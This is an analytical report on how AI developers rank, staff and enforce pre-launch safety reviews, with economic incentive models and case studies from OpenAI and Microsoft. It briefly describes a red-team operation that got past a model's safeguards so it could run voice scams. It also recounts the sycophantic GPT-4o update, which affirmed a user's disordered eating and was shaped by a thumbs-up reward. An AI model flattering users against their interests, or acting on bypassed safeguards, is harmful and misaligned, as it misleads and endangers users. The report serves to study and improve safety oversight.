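Thompson sampling accounts for uncertainty, which gives untested scenarios a chance of being run. For each scenario, it keeps a range of plausible failure rates, picks one at random, and multiplies it by the impact score. It then runs the scenario with the highest result. A scenario that has passed ten trials will usually be assigned a low failure rate, but an untested one could be assigned almost any rate, so its result is sometimes the highest.

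Most of the improvement at 50 trials came from multiplying impact by failure rate (p × H, without the other terms). Better exploration mattered more at 300 trials. The simpler method in the third row always chose scenarios at random 10% of the time, whereas Thompson sampling explored less as it learned more. By analogy, a review team might reserve a lot of time for a new kind of product and reduce that time as evidence comes in.

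These percentages probably overstate the benefit for a review team. A method earned points each time a scenario failed, even if it had failed before, but a reviewer who has found a serious flaw can usually send the product back without finding it again. The share of trials spent on scenarios that never failed is more relevant. It was 34% of the first 50 trials when all scenarios were tested equally, compared with under 3% for Thompson sampling. The experiment covered one airline test set and one older model, GPT-4o, and none of the methods considered the cost of a trial. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario as safe because it received few trials.

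At Microsoft, the Emerging Technologies programme and the red team spend time on unfamiliar risks. In one operation, red-teamers wanted to know whether a new model could run scams without human help. They got round its safeguards, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech software so it could talk with a victim. Safety benchmarks would have been of limited use here because they measure harms that people already understand.

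How much time to reserve is mostly a matter of judgement. The researchers chose the 10% used in the airline experiment, so it is not evidence that 10% is the right share.

### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can also learn about a product by releasing it in stages. Suppose it offers the memory feature to 5% of users for four weeks. If the feature has a serious flaw that would cause 20 units of harm in a full year's release, spread evenly over 50 weeks, the trial causes 20 × 0.05 × 4/50 = 0.08 units. If monitoring is as likely as a review to catch the flaw and get it fixed, the trial averts almost as much expected harm as the review would (1.2 units), and may use fewer expert hours.

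But a trial may be too small to reveal a rare problem. If a flaw appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of including a single case. It would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance, and somebody would still have to notice the flaw. The early users may also differ from later ones. Microsoft first released Copilot Health to selected American adults, and their experience is weak evidence of how it would affect teenagers or people who rely on another health system.

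Staged release is a much weaker substitute for review when a single user could do enormous damage. Someone trying to make a pathogen might be among the first 5% of users given access, and delaying the other 95% would not reduce the harm that person could do. A limited release is also a poor way to learn about the immediate or irreparable harms that OpenAI's framework tracks. OpenAI notes that experience from past deployments helps with existing risks, but that new, severe risks may require safeguards against harms that have never happened.

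The developer must also be able to end the trial. It can switch off a hosted feature, but it can't recall copies of a model once it publishes the weights. Sinha and colleagues similarly point out that developers can't fix vulnerabilities in open models after release. Nearly all the useful review of open models therefore has to happen before release.

### What companies disclose about the order

No developer appears to have published how it ranks launches waiting for review. The rules described earlier from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta cover when to assess a model or how to classify a launch, but not which of two waiting launches to review first. Microsoft and OpenAI disclose some of their priorities, but apparently not a formula or a queue order.

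Microsoft directs its red team to "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". That resembles ranking by H with some time reserved for the unfamiliar, but it leaves open which product comes first when a familiar one could do great harm and a new one probably couldn't. The red team also uses automated tools because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the growing number and variety of products made fully manual testing impractical. In the formula, automation lowers c, so the same staff can review more of the list.

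OpenAI explicitly ranks some risks by severity. It tests biological capabilities before chemical ones because biological threats could do more harm, and uses the biological results as indicators for both. This saves work, but it could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry. OpenAI also prioritizes research on nuclear risks over research on radiological ones. Staff can use these priorities to decide which danger to study first, but not which of two launches to review first.

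Outsiders can't tell whether a launch was reviewed first because it was risky, because its review was short, or because an executive wanted it released. A developer could clear up some of this by publishing how long launches in each risk category waited and how many hours of expert review they received. It has a better reason to keep the exact formula for ranking launches private, since product teams could use it to tailor their answers and get a faster or lighter review.

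## What do product teams know that reviewers do not, and when will they disclose it?

To rank launches by expected harm, reviewers must estimate how likely each one is to have a serious flaw and how much harm the flaw would do. The product team often knows more about both. Whether it shares what it knows depends partly on how that would affect its launch date. Economic models describe this trade-off precisely but leave a lot out. Interviews with people who work on responsible AI (trying to make AI products fair, safe and accountable) show more of what happens inside companies, though mostly from the reviewers' side.

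### What the team can see

The team behind the invented travel assistant might know several things that its questionnaire would miss.

| Subject | What the team might know | How a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Trial users ask whether they are well enough to fly | Read a sample of usage records |
| Weak tests | The tests for hidden instructions used only English emails | Read the test cases, not just the score |
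| Planned changes | Next month's update will let it pay without asking | Compare the team's plans and code with its answers |
| Likely misuse | A colleague used a shared mailbox to find out where someone else was travelling | Try the same thing, or ask the support staff |

People can use a product very differently from how it is described, in ways a reviewer who has read only the description might not expect. For example, health questions dominate the use of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, on phones. According to Microsoft, nearly one in five health conversations involve people assessing their own symptoms.

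Even when someone on the team knows how people use the product, that knowledge may not reach the questionnaire. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025 and found that companies mostly involve users late in development, often through user experience researchers. If an engineer fills in the questionnaire, those researchers' findings may stay in a different document.

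Weak tests are harder to spot because a good score doesn't show what the team left out. For example, a team may know that it ran out of time to test other languages, while the reviewer sees only a 98% pass rate. Sometimes the team doesn't know its tests are weak either. One study in the review found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding which ones suited their product.

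Planned changes are the easiest for a product team to leave out without being dishonest, because plans often fall through. But if an update doesn't trigger another review, approving this month's version may in effect approve next month's too.

### What launch rewards do to risk discovery

Zvika Krieger, the former Meta director who described some self-assessments as box-checking, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. They may therefore fail to recognise a risk, and they have little reason to look for one.

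Training can help with the lack of expertise, but it doesn't change what a company rewards. Microsoft says that more than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on threats to AI agents.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. In a simplified version of their model, an engineer's payoff is:

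w + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here w is a fixed salary, t₁ is the time she spends getting the product launched, and t₂ is the time she spends looking for risks. The company pays her b₁ for the results of each hour of launch work and b₂ for the results of each hour of risk discovery, and C is the burden of her total hours. Moving an hour from risk discovery to launch work leaves C unchanged and gains her b₁ − b₂. If b₁ is larger than b₂, she moves every hour she can to launch work. She will divide her time between the two tasks only if an extra hour earns the same in both.

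Suppose the engineer is content to work 40 hours a week on a fixed salary, and spends 30 of them building the assistant and 10 trying to break it. The company then offers a bonus for launching early. She now works 44 hours and spends them all on building, which raises her measurable output by nearly half but leaves nobody trying to break the assistant.

The company could also pay engineers for discovering risks, but discovery is hard to measure. A short list of risks could mean that the product is safe or that nobody looked carefully. If the company paid for each risk reported, engineers could fill the list with trivial ones.

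Holmström and Milgrom showed that when the hard-to-measure task is essential, the best bonus for the measurable task can be zero, even though the employer could easily pay one. They also found reasons to put easily measured and hard-to-measure work in separate jobs. An AI developer could therefore weaken its rewards for launch speed, or give risk discovery to people who don't receive those rewards.

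The engineer abandons testing completely only because of the model's assumption that she doesn't care how she divides her time, and real engineers often do care. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics staff at technology companies generally described product teams as agreeable and willing to help. Launch rewards are therefore more likely to reduce the time engineers spend on risk than to eliminate it.

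A team can also understate a risk without lying. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of AI practitioners' experiences, describes cultures that put speed and measurable performance ahead of sustained ethical reflection. It suggests that deadlines and targets narrow people's moral reasoning. An engineer working under those pressures may sincerely rate a risky deployment as low risk.

### How often must reviewers check?

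Suppose a team knows that its launch is high-risk. If it says so, it must wait D weeks for a review. If it falsely declares the launch low-risk, reviewers audit it with probability q. An audited team must still wait D weeks and also receives a penalty F, measured in weeks of delay.

The honest declaration costs D, and the false one costs q(D + F) on average. Honesty therefore pays when:

q ≥ D ÷ (D + F)

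| Review delay, D | Penalty, F | Lowest audit rate at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 20% |
| 2 weeks | half a week | 80% |
| half a week | 8 weeks | 6% |
| half a week | half a week | 50% |

If a review takes two weeks and the penalty for hiding a risk is serious, reviewers need to audit 20% of low-risk declarations to deter teams from hiding risks. If the penalty is only half a week, they need to audit 80%, which would leave little reason to have triage. With the serious penalty, shortening the review from two weeks to half a week reduces the necessary audit rate from 20% to about 6%, because teams have less to gain from hiding a risk.

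A small random audit gives a team little reason to be honest. The earlier triage example included a random audit of 5% of the launches that software passed automatically. At that rate, the penalty would have to be 38 weeks to deter a team facing a two-week review, and few companies would impose that on a product they wanted to sell.

Audits also miss some false declarations. If an auditor recognises only half of those she examines, the necessary audit rate doubles from 20% to 40%. With the half-week penalty, even auditing every launch wouldn't be enough. An auditor can probably find a payment function in the code, but she is much less likely to discover an engineer's unrecorded doubts about a test.

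Heavy penalties can also discourage teams from looking for problems. A team that never tested the assistant in other languages can truthfully say that it knew of no weakness there. The developer can reduce this temptation by treating a missing test as a high-risk answer, so that teams that skip the test also incur D.

The penalty for misleading reviewers must be one that executives will enforce even if they wanted the launch themselves. One possibility is to withdraw automatic approval from the team's next few launches. This slows the team down and gives reviewers a closer look at a group that has already misled them.

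### Which claims are worth checking

Economists have studied similar problems under the name costly verification. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Robert Townsend (1979) considered a borrower who knows how well an investment turned out and a lender who must pay to check. When the lender can't check at random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay.

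The lender therefore inspects only the claim that a dishonest borrower would want to make. At an AI developer, the equivalent claim is that a deployment is low risk. A team that declares a high risk accepts a delay, so reviewers have less need to check whether it is exaggerating. Townsend also noted that checking claims at random can be cheaper than checking them every time, and the audit condition relies on the same idea.

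Teams competing for a reviewer's time may exaggerate, since each wants to go first. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, 2014) studies how an owner should give one item to one of several people who all want it, when the owner can check their claims but can't charge them. The item could be next week's opening in the review schedule.

Under their solution, the developer names a favoured team and sets a threshold, say 10 units of value lost for each week of delay. If every other team's claim, minus the cost of checking it, is below 10, the favoured team gets the opening without a check. If any other team's claim is above 10 after that subtraction, the developer checks the team with the highest remaining claim, which may be the favoured team, and gives it the opening if the claim is true.

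Suppose a check costs 1 unit, the favoured team claims to lose 9 a week, and two other teams claim to lose 14 and 12. The developer checks the team that claimed 14. If that team were really losing only 6, it would be checked but would not get the opening.

This would discourage product teams from exaggerating the cost of delay, which can distort a review queue. But it assumes that a check always reveals the truth, and a forecast of lost sales is much harder to verify than a fact about the product.

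### Don't product teams pay for incidents too?

Product teams also suffer when a launch goes wrong, because they may have to work through the weekend, withdraw the feature and explain themselves to executives. OpenAI's researchers lost access to their long-running model after it misbehaved. One former Meta employee told NPR that faster risk assessment "almost seems self-defeating", because outsiders who scrutinize new products regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

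The audit condition can include this cost. Let r be the chance that an unreviewed flaw causes an incident, and L the number of weeks the team would lose as a result. If a review would prevent the incident, honesty pays when:

q ≥ (D − rL) ÷ (D + F − rL)

Suppose there is a 5% chance of an incident that would delay the team by 20 weeks. The expected loss, rL, is one week. With a two-week review and an eight-week penalty, the audit rate needed to get the team to declare the risk falls from 20% to 11%. If the expected loss were two weeks or more, the team would have reason to declare the risk even without audits.

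But if the chance of an incident is only 1%, the necessary audit rate is still 18%. Fear of an incident therefore encourages teams to disclose common faults much more than rare catastrophes, which are the main concern of the frontier frameworks.

The team may also bear only a small part of the cost. Meta has invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme, on top of its $5 billion privacy settlement, according to a company statement reported in TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025). No product team could pay sums like these, and users bear some of the harm.

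People also change jobs before the consequences of their decisions appear. One intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had had three bosses in three months. A manager who expects to change jobs before a flaw is found has less reason to wait for a review, even if an incident would be very expensive for the company.

### What reviewers are afraid of

Reviewers have their own reasons to hold a launch or let it through. Suppose releasing a serious flaw would harm the company by 100 units, a delay would harm it by 2, and a review would certainly catch the flaw. The company should hold the launch if the chance of a flaw is above 2 ÷ 100, or 2%.

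If the reviewer would get 10 units of blame for missing the flaw and 1 for causing the delay, she will hold the launch only when the chance of a flaw is above 10%, and will let through many launches that the company would be better off holding. If she would get 100 units for the flaw and half a unit for the delay, she will hold any launch where the chance is above 0.5%, and many teams will wait unnecessarily.

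Reviewers are usually blamed sooner for a delay than for a missed harm. A product manager complains the same week, whereas the harm may take years to appear. A reviewer who prevents a harm has little to show for it. Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern whose job was to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a platform unrestricted than by restricting it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that concrete.

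Reviewers also depend on the people they review. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI, and in 2022 spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and other events. Interviewees said that product managers controlled the time and money for extra tests, and resisted changes that would delay a launch. One researcher said she had to ask engineers for help, but not too often, because she needed to stay on good terms with them.

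This dependence can affect which teams reviewers spend time with. Some interviewees worked closely with teams that welcomed them and gave up on teams that were indifferent or frustrated. Even if a company ranks risks sensibly, its reviewers could spend most of their time with the most cooperative teams, which may not have the riskiest products.

An uncooperative team may also believe it has nothing to disclose. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

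### Have conditions improved since 2019?

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did so outside their official jobs. Most said that the incentives of individuals and teams didn't match their organisation's stated mission.

The companies usually acted after outside pressure, especially bad publicity. Some practitioners therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed.

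Deng and colleagues found that the work has since become more professional. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and mandatory checklists more often than earlier ones. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that people around them were taking AI ethics more seriously.

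More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners in recent studies describe shallow tests done on a product team's schedule, and resistance from leaders when the work costs money or would delay a launch. Startups seem to support responsible-AI work even less than large companies do.

Researchers often interview people whose job is to push for the work, and those people have good reason to notice obstacles. The figure of 120 studies therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of companies neglect the work. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments.

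Much of this research also concerns fairness and transparency in ordinary products, so it is fairly good evidence about the pressures on a team launching a chatbot but weaker evidence about how OpenAI's safety staff handle a model with dangerous capabilities. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them useful experience of the industry and a stake in its reputation.

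### Reviewers inside the product team

An embedded reviewer works alongside the product team, so she can notice a weak test or a change of plan before anyone reports it on a form. She can also raise problems early, when they are easier to fix. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them during design, but everyone had to scramble to make changes when teams came to them just before launch. Early involvement therefore reduces D, which makes honesty more attractive even if reviewers audit no more often.

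The company may judge the reviewer by the same measures as the product team. In Rakova and colleagues' interviews, practitioners on product teams said they often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers. If the company judges the reviewer this way, the multitask problem applies to her too. She may know about the weak test but gain nothing by mentioning it.

Microsoft's figures suggest that embedded staff can bring cases to central reviewers. Members of its responsible-AI community who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases in the year to June 2026. Microsoft doesn't say how many cases they failed to submit, or who decides their pay and promotion.

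It seems best for an embedded reviewer to sit with the product team while the central safety office evaluates her performance. The team may then be more careful about what it says in front of her. But she would still see more than a reviewer who had only the questionnaire, and she could report it without risking a bad evaluation from the team.

### A separate reporting line

Holmström and Milgrom's case for separate jobs suggests going further and keeping some reviewers outside the product organisation. Those reviewers wouldn't depend on a product manager for their budget or promotion, but they would lose some of the everyday contact through which they learn about a product.

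A reviewer who reports independently of the product team may still have to persuade an executive who wants the launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 75% for explaining how it makes launch decisions, but 0% for having a dedicated management-level risk committee that meets regularly, because the paper found no mention of one.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that competition can reduce reviewers' influence while the formal structure stays in place. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents. These documents rarely show how often executives follow reviewers' advice, so the argument is plausible but hard to confirm.

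In a workshop Rakova and colleagues held, several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Such a veto would protect a reviewer from pressure to approve a launch, but it would also give a lot of power to someone who might be blamed for every incident and rarely for a delay, like the reviewer who held everything above 0.5%.

### Internal audit

Somebody also needs to check the reviewers. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes an internal audit group that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The product team would manage the risks of its own launch, the central review team would support and challenge that team, and internal audit would tell the board whether the whole process worked. Banks and most listed companies already divide responsibility for risk in a similar way.

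Auditors could compare a sample of low-risk declarations with the code and test records, without repeating every safety test, to find out whether reviewers had noticed any false answers. They could also check that executives had imposed the promised penalty. The board would then learn whether q and F in the audit condition were as high in practice as on paper.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare the practical demands of different kinds of audit. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of governance, such as approval gates and the power to override them, cost less and cause little delay. Checking intake answers falls in between, because the auditor needs to understand the product but doesn't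 have to measure everything the model can do.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Most of this research comes from outside AI, and companies that already take controls seriously may be more likely to pay for good auditors. He also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. An auditor who has never worked with AI agents might accept the English-only test without questioning it.

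In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers extended to company-wide governance. Developers had mostly commissioned tests of particular models and safeguards, along with security certificates. A good result on any of these is weak evidence that a product team answered its questionnaire truthfully.

### Protected reporting

Some information will reach reviewers only if an individual decides to tell them. Suppose eight engineers know that their team's declaration is false, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. With a two-week review and an eight-week penalty, a 20% chance of being reported is enough to make honesty the team's better option, so reviewers wouldn't have to audit anything.

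If fear of retaliation reduces each engineer's chance to 1%, the total falls to 8%. It could be lower, because colleagues who share a manager are likely to share that fear.

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed described this fear as part of the job. One man had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected that he would have to expose a problem close to a launch, and he had no protection if he did. Several said that people from marginalised backgrounds faced greater risks when they spoke up.

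Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy and process to address concerns about AI, but it doesn't report how many people have used them or what happened afterwards. Schuett suggests that internal audit could receive such reports, which would give employees a way to reach the board without going through the executives responsible for the launch.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects whistleblowing employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That description fits a safety reviewer well but may not cover a product engineer who knows that nobody tested the assistant in any language but English.

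## What happened when launch dates and reviews conflicted?

Public evidence from a few launches at OpenAI and its partner Microsoft shows what happened when reviewers objected but the company wanted to launch. For each launch, it helps to know what the rule required, who had the relevant information, who decided, and what followed. Former executives and directors described the events of 2022 and 2023, some of them under oath. Anonymous staff told newspapers about shortened tests in 2024 and 2025. The fullest account is OpenAI's own, about a ChatGPT update it had to withdraw.

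### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so in 2021 the two companies set up a joint review process, run by a Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In a response to the British government, Microsoft (2023) explained that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Part of the reviewers' job was to find out what the model could do.

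The DSB's review was supposed to come before any launch. But Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's public release and without the DSB's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Windows Central summarises. OpenAI's directors, who sat on a separate board, didn't know about the test. One of them heard about it from an employee after a directors' meeting that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes Altman's failure to mention the test in its account of how the directors came to distrust him.

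Microsoft had described its work in India differently. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". Microsoft was answering questions about Sydney, the chatbot in its Bing search engine that had disturbed some early users. The statement does not rule out a later test of GPT-4.

Reviewers can block only the launches they know about. In this case, one of the two companies that had agreed to the rule apparently went ahead with a launch without the other's directors knowing. The reported damage was to the directors' trust, and neither account describes harm to users in India.

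The directors also had trouble learning what the DSB had decided. It didn't send its decisions straight to them, so they relied on Altman's summary. In winter 2022, he told them that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need the board's approval?

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, was about whether the launch needed the DSB's review. The best evidence comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses the company of abandoning its charitable purpose.

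In sworn video testimony heard in court in May 2026, Mira Murati said Altman had told her, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which relays a report in The Verge. A trial report reposted by SarkariForms connects the episode to GPT-4 Turbo. According to that report, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model's launch and had wrongly cited the legal department.

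On this account, the lawyers knew whether they had granted an exemption, and Murati heard about it from an executive who could gain from a quick launch. She worried about such relayed messages more widely, and in testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". A developer can easily guard against this by requiring whoever grants an exemption to send it to the reviewers in writing.

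It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contends that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's reported answers support the claim about the false statement, but they don't establish that the model was released unreviewed, because somebody could have sent it to the DSB anyway. Molo put his version to David Schizer, an expert on how nonprofits should behave, who said that a board could not accept such conduct. But Molo had asked Schizer to assume that version was true, so his answer is not evidence for it.

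Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's argument that the lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company. That is a fair reason for caution about Molo's claims. It is a weaker reason to doubt Murati, who was a witness and not the person suing, though she too now runs an AI company. Her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because she could be prosecuted for lying, but she was recalling a conversation from years earlier.

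OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and he returned within days. The directors had several other complaints, including his ownership of the company's startup fund, so the removal can't be attributed solely to his avoiding a safety review.

### A week to test GPT-4o

By May 2024 OpenAI had a new protocol for testing whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The company's leadership had set a launch date that month for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* says, citing three people who spoke to the Washington Post, that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed up the new tests and finished them in a week. One person said, "We basically failed at the process."

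The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. This suggests that executives expected the tests to end in approval, though it is weak evidence on its own because large events need early bookings.

According to the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said the preparedness team, which ran the tests, had the full support of top executives. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints, because executives can support a team in every other way and still give it too little time.

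Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI timed the GPT-4o demonstration to draw attention away from Google, which was about to present new features for its own chatbot. Deadlines like this are especially hard on reviewers. The scheduling rules in the earlier section treat each week of delay as equally harmful, but a delay of just three days could lose most of the benefit of launching before a competitor's event. A reviewer who needs three more days may therefore be asking executives to give up most of that benefit. Starting the review earlier is much easier, but it requires the product team to finish the model earlier.

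The safety team had the test results and knew how rushed the testing was, but leadership launched GPT-4o on schedule. The employees complained about the process but didn't claim that a longer test would have found a danger.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, published the same month, relies on automated tests to keep up with frequent releases. It sets no minimum number of days for a review, so a short test doesn't violate the framework.

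Whether a short test is good enough depends on the kind of flaw. A model can answer a fixed set of questions overnight, so giving it another month would be pointless. People looking for an unexpected flaw need time to try things. If they would take eight weeks on average to find a particular flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day, they have a 63% chance of finding it in eight weeks but only a 12% chance in one week. Doubling the number of testers for that week raises the chance to about 22%, if the new testers are as good and don't repeat the others' work. The developer would need eight times as many testers to make up for the lost seven weeks.

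### The update that made ChatGPT sycophantic

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic: it tried to please people even when that was bad for them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote some. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

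On 2 May OpenAI published a much longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It describes the failed review in unusual detail, and nearly everything known about the internal decision comes from it. OpenAI had the best access to the facts but also an interest in how people understood them, so its admissions are more persuasive than its reassurances.

#### What the checks covered

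OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What staff looked at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
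| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. These focused mostly on people trying to misuse the model, but a sycophantic model can also harm people who have no bad intentions. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It red-teamed frontier models and risky new kinds of product, whereas this was the latest in a series of updates to a model already in use.

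OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as users becoming emotionally reliant on the model. But nobody had turned that research into a test that an update had to pass before launch.

#### Why separate improvements went wrong together

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff often test small changes to this process separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up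 and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a candid answer gets 8 points from the main signal and a flattering one gets 7, while users rate them 5 and 9. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of its signal score and its user rating.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
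| 10%, before any change | 7.70 | 7.20 |
| 18%, after either change alone | 7.46 | 7.36 |
| 26%, after both changes | 7.22 | 7.52 |

Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so a reviewer who tested each separately would approve both. With both, training would favour flattery. OpenAI's real changes were more varied than two adjustments to one weight, but reviewers still need to test the finished combination for the behaviour they care about. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but without a test for sycophancy.

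#### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI had to decide whether to proceed when its metrics were good but some expert testers were uneasy about the model. The testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". It doesn't say which person or committee made the decision.

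OpenAI mentions no outside deadline in its account. It had released five major updates of this kind since launching GPT-4o the previous May, roughly one every ten weeks, so waiting another week would probably have hurt it much less than missing a date chosen to upstage Google. OpenAI seems to have overruled the testers because they couldn't express their concern as a number.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had partly trained the update to earn thumbs-ups and the A/B test counted thumbs-ups. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well on the test whether or not it has become sycophantic.

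Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural flaw, and expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to about 31%. If users approve of 90% of both sound and flawed updates, because the flaw is flattery, their approval leaves the chance at 31%. OpenAI could reasonably have used the user test to learn whether people enjoyed the update, but it shouldn't have let the result override the testers' warning.

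#### The withdrawal

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

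OpenAI found the problem fairly quickly by monitoring the model after release, but hundreds of millions of people could have used it in the meantime. A slower rollout would have reduced that number, but it might not have exposed the problem any sooner if OpenAI had kept relying on thumbs-up ratings, since the small group in the A/B test had already liked the model.

Software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's initial explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the longer one, which he compared to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. He was praising the disclosure, and a good explanation of a failure doesn't show that a company has fixed its process.

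#### The new reasons to block a launch

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behavioural problems as possible reasons to block a launch, including problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also committed to blocking a launch on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease in April could have been enough to stop the update.

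The company made several smaller changes too. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and promised to give more weight to interactive testing. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly. Their comments can include reasons, unlike a thumbs-down, but volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and technically confident than most users. OpenAI had not proactively announced this update because it expected the change to be small. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

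These changes address the failure well, but the main one is hard to apply consistently. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers must object, how serious the objection must be, or who decides whether they are right. Testers rely partly on taste, and almost any change to a model's personality will bother someone.

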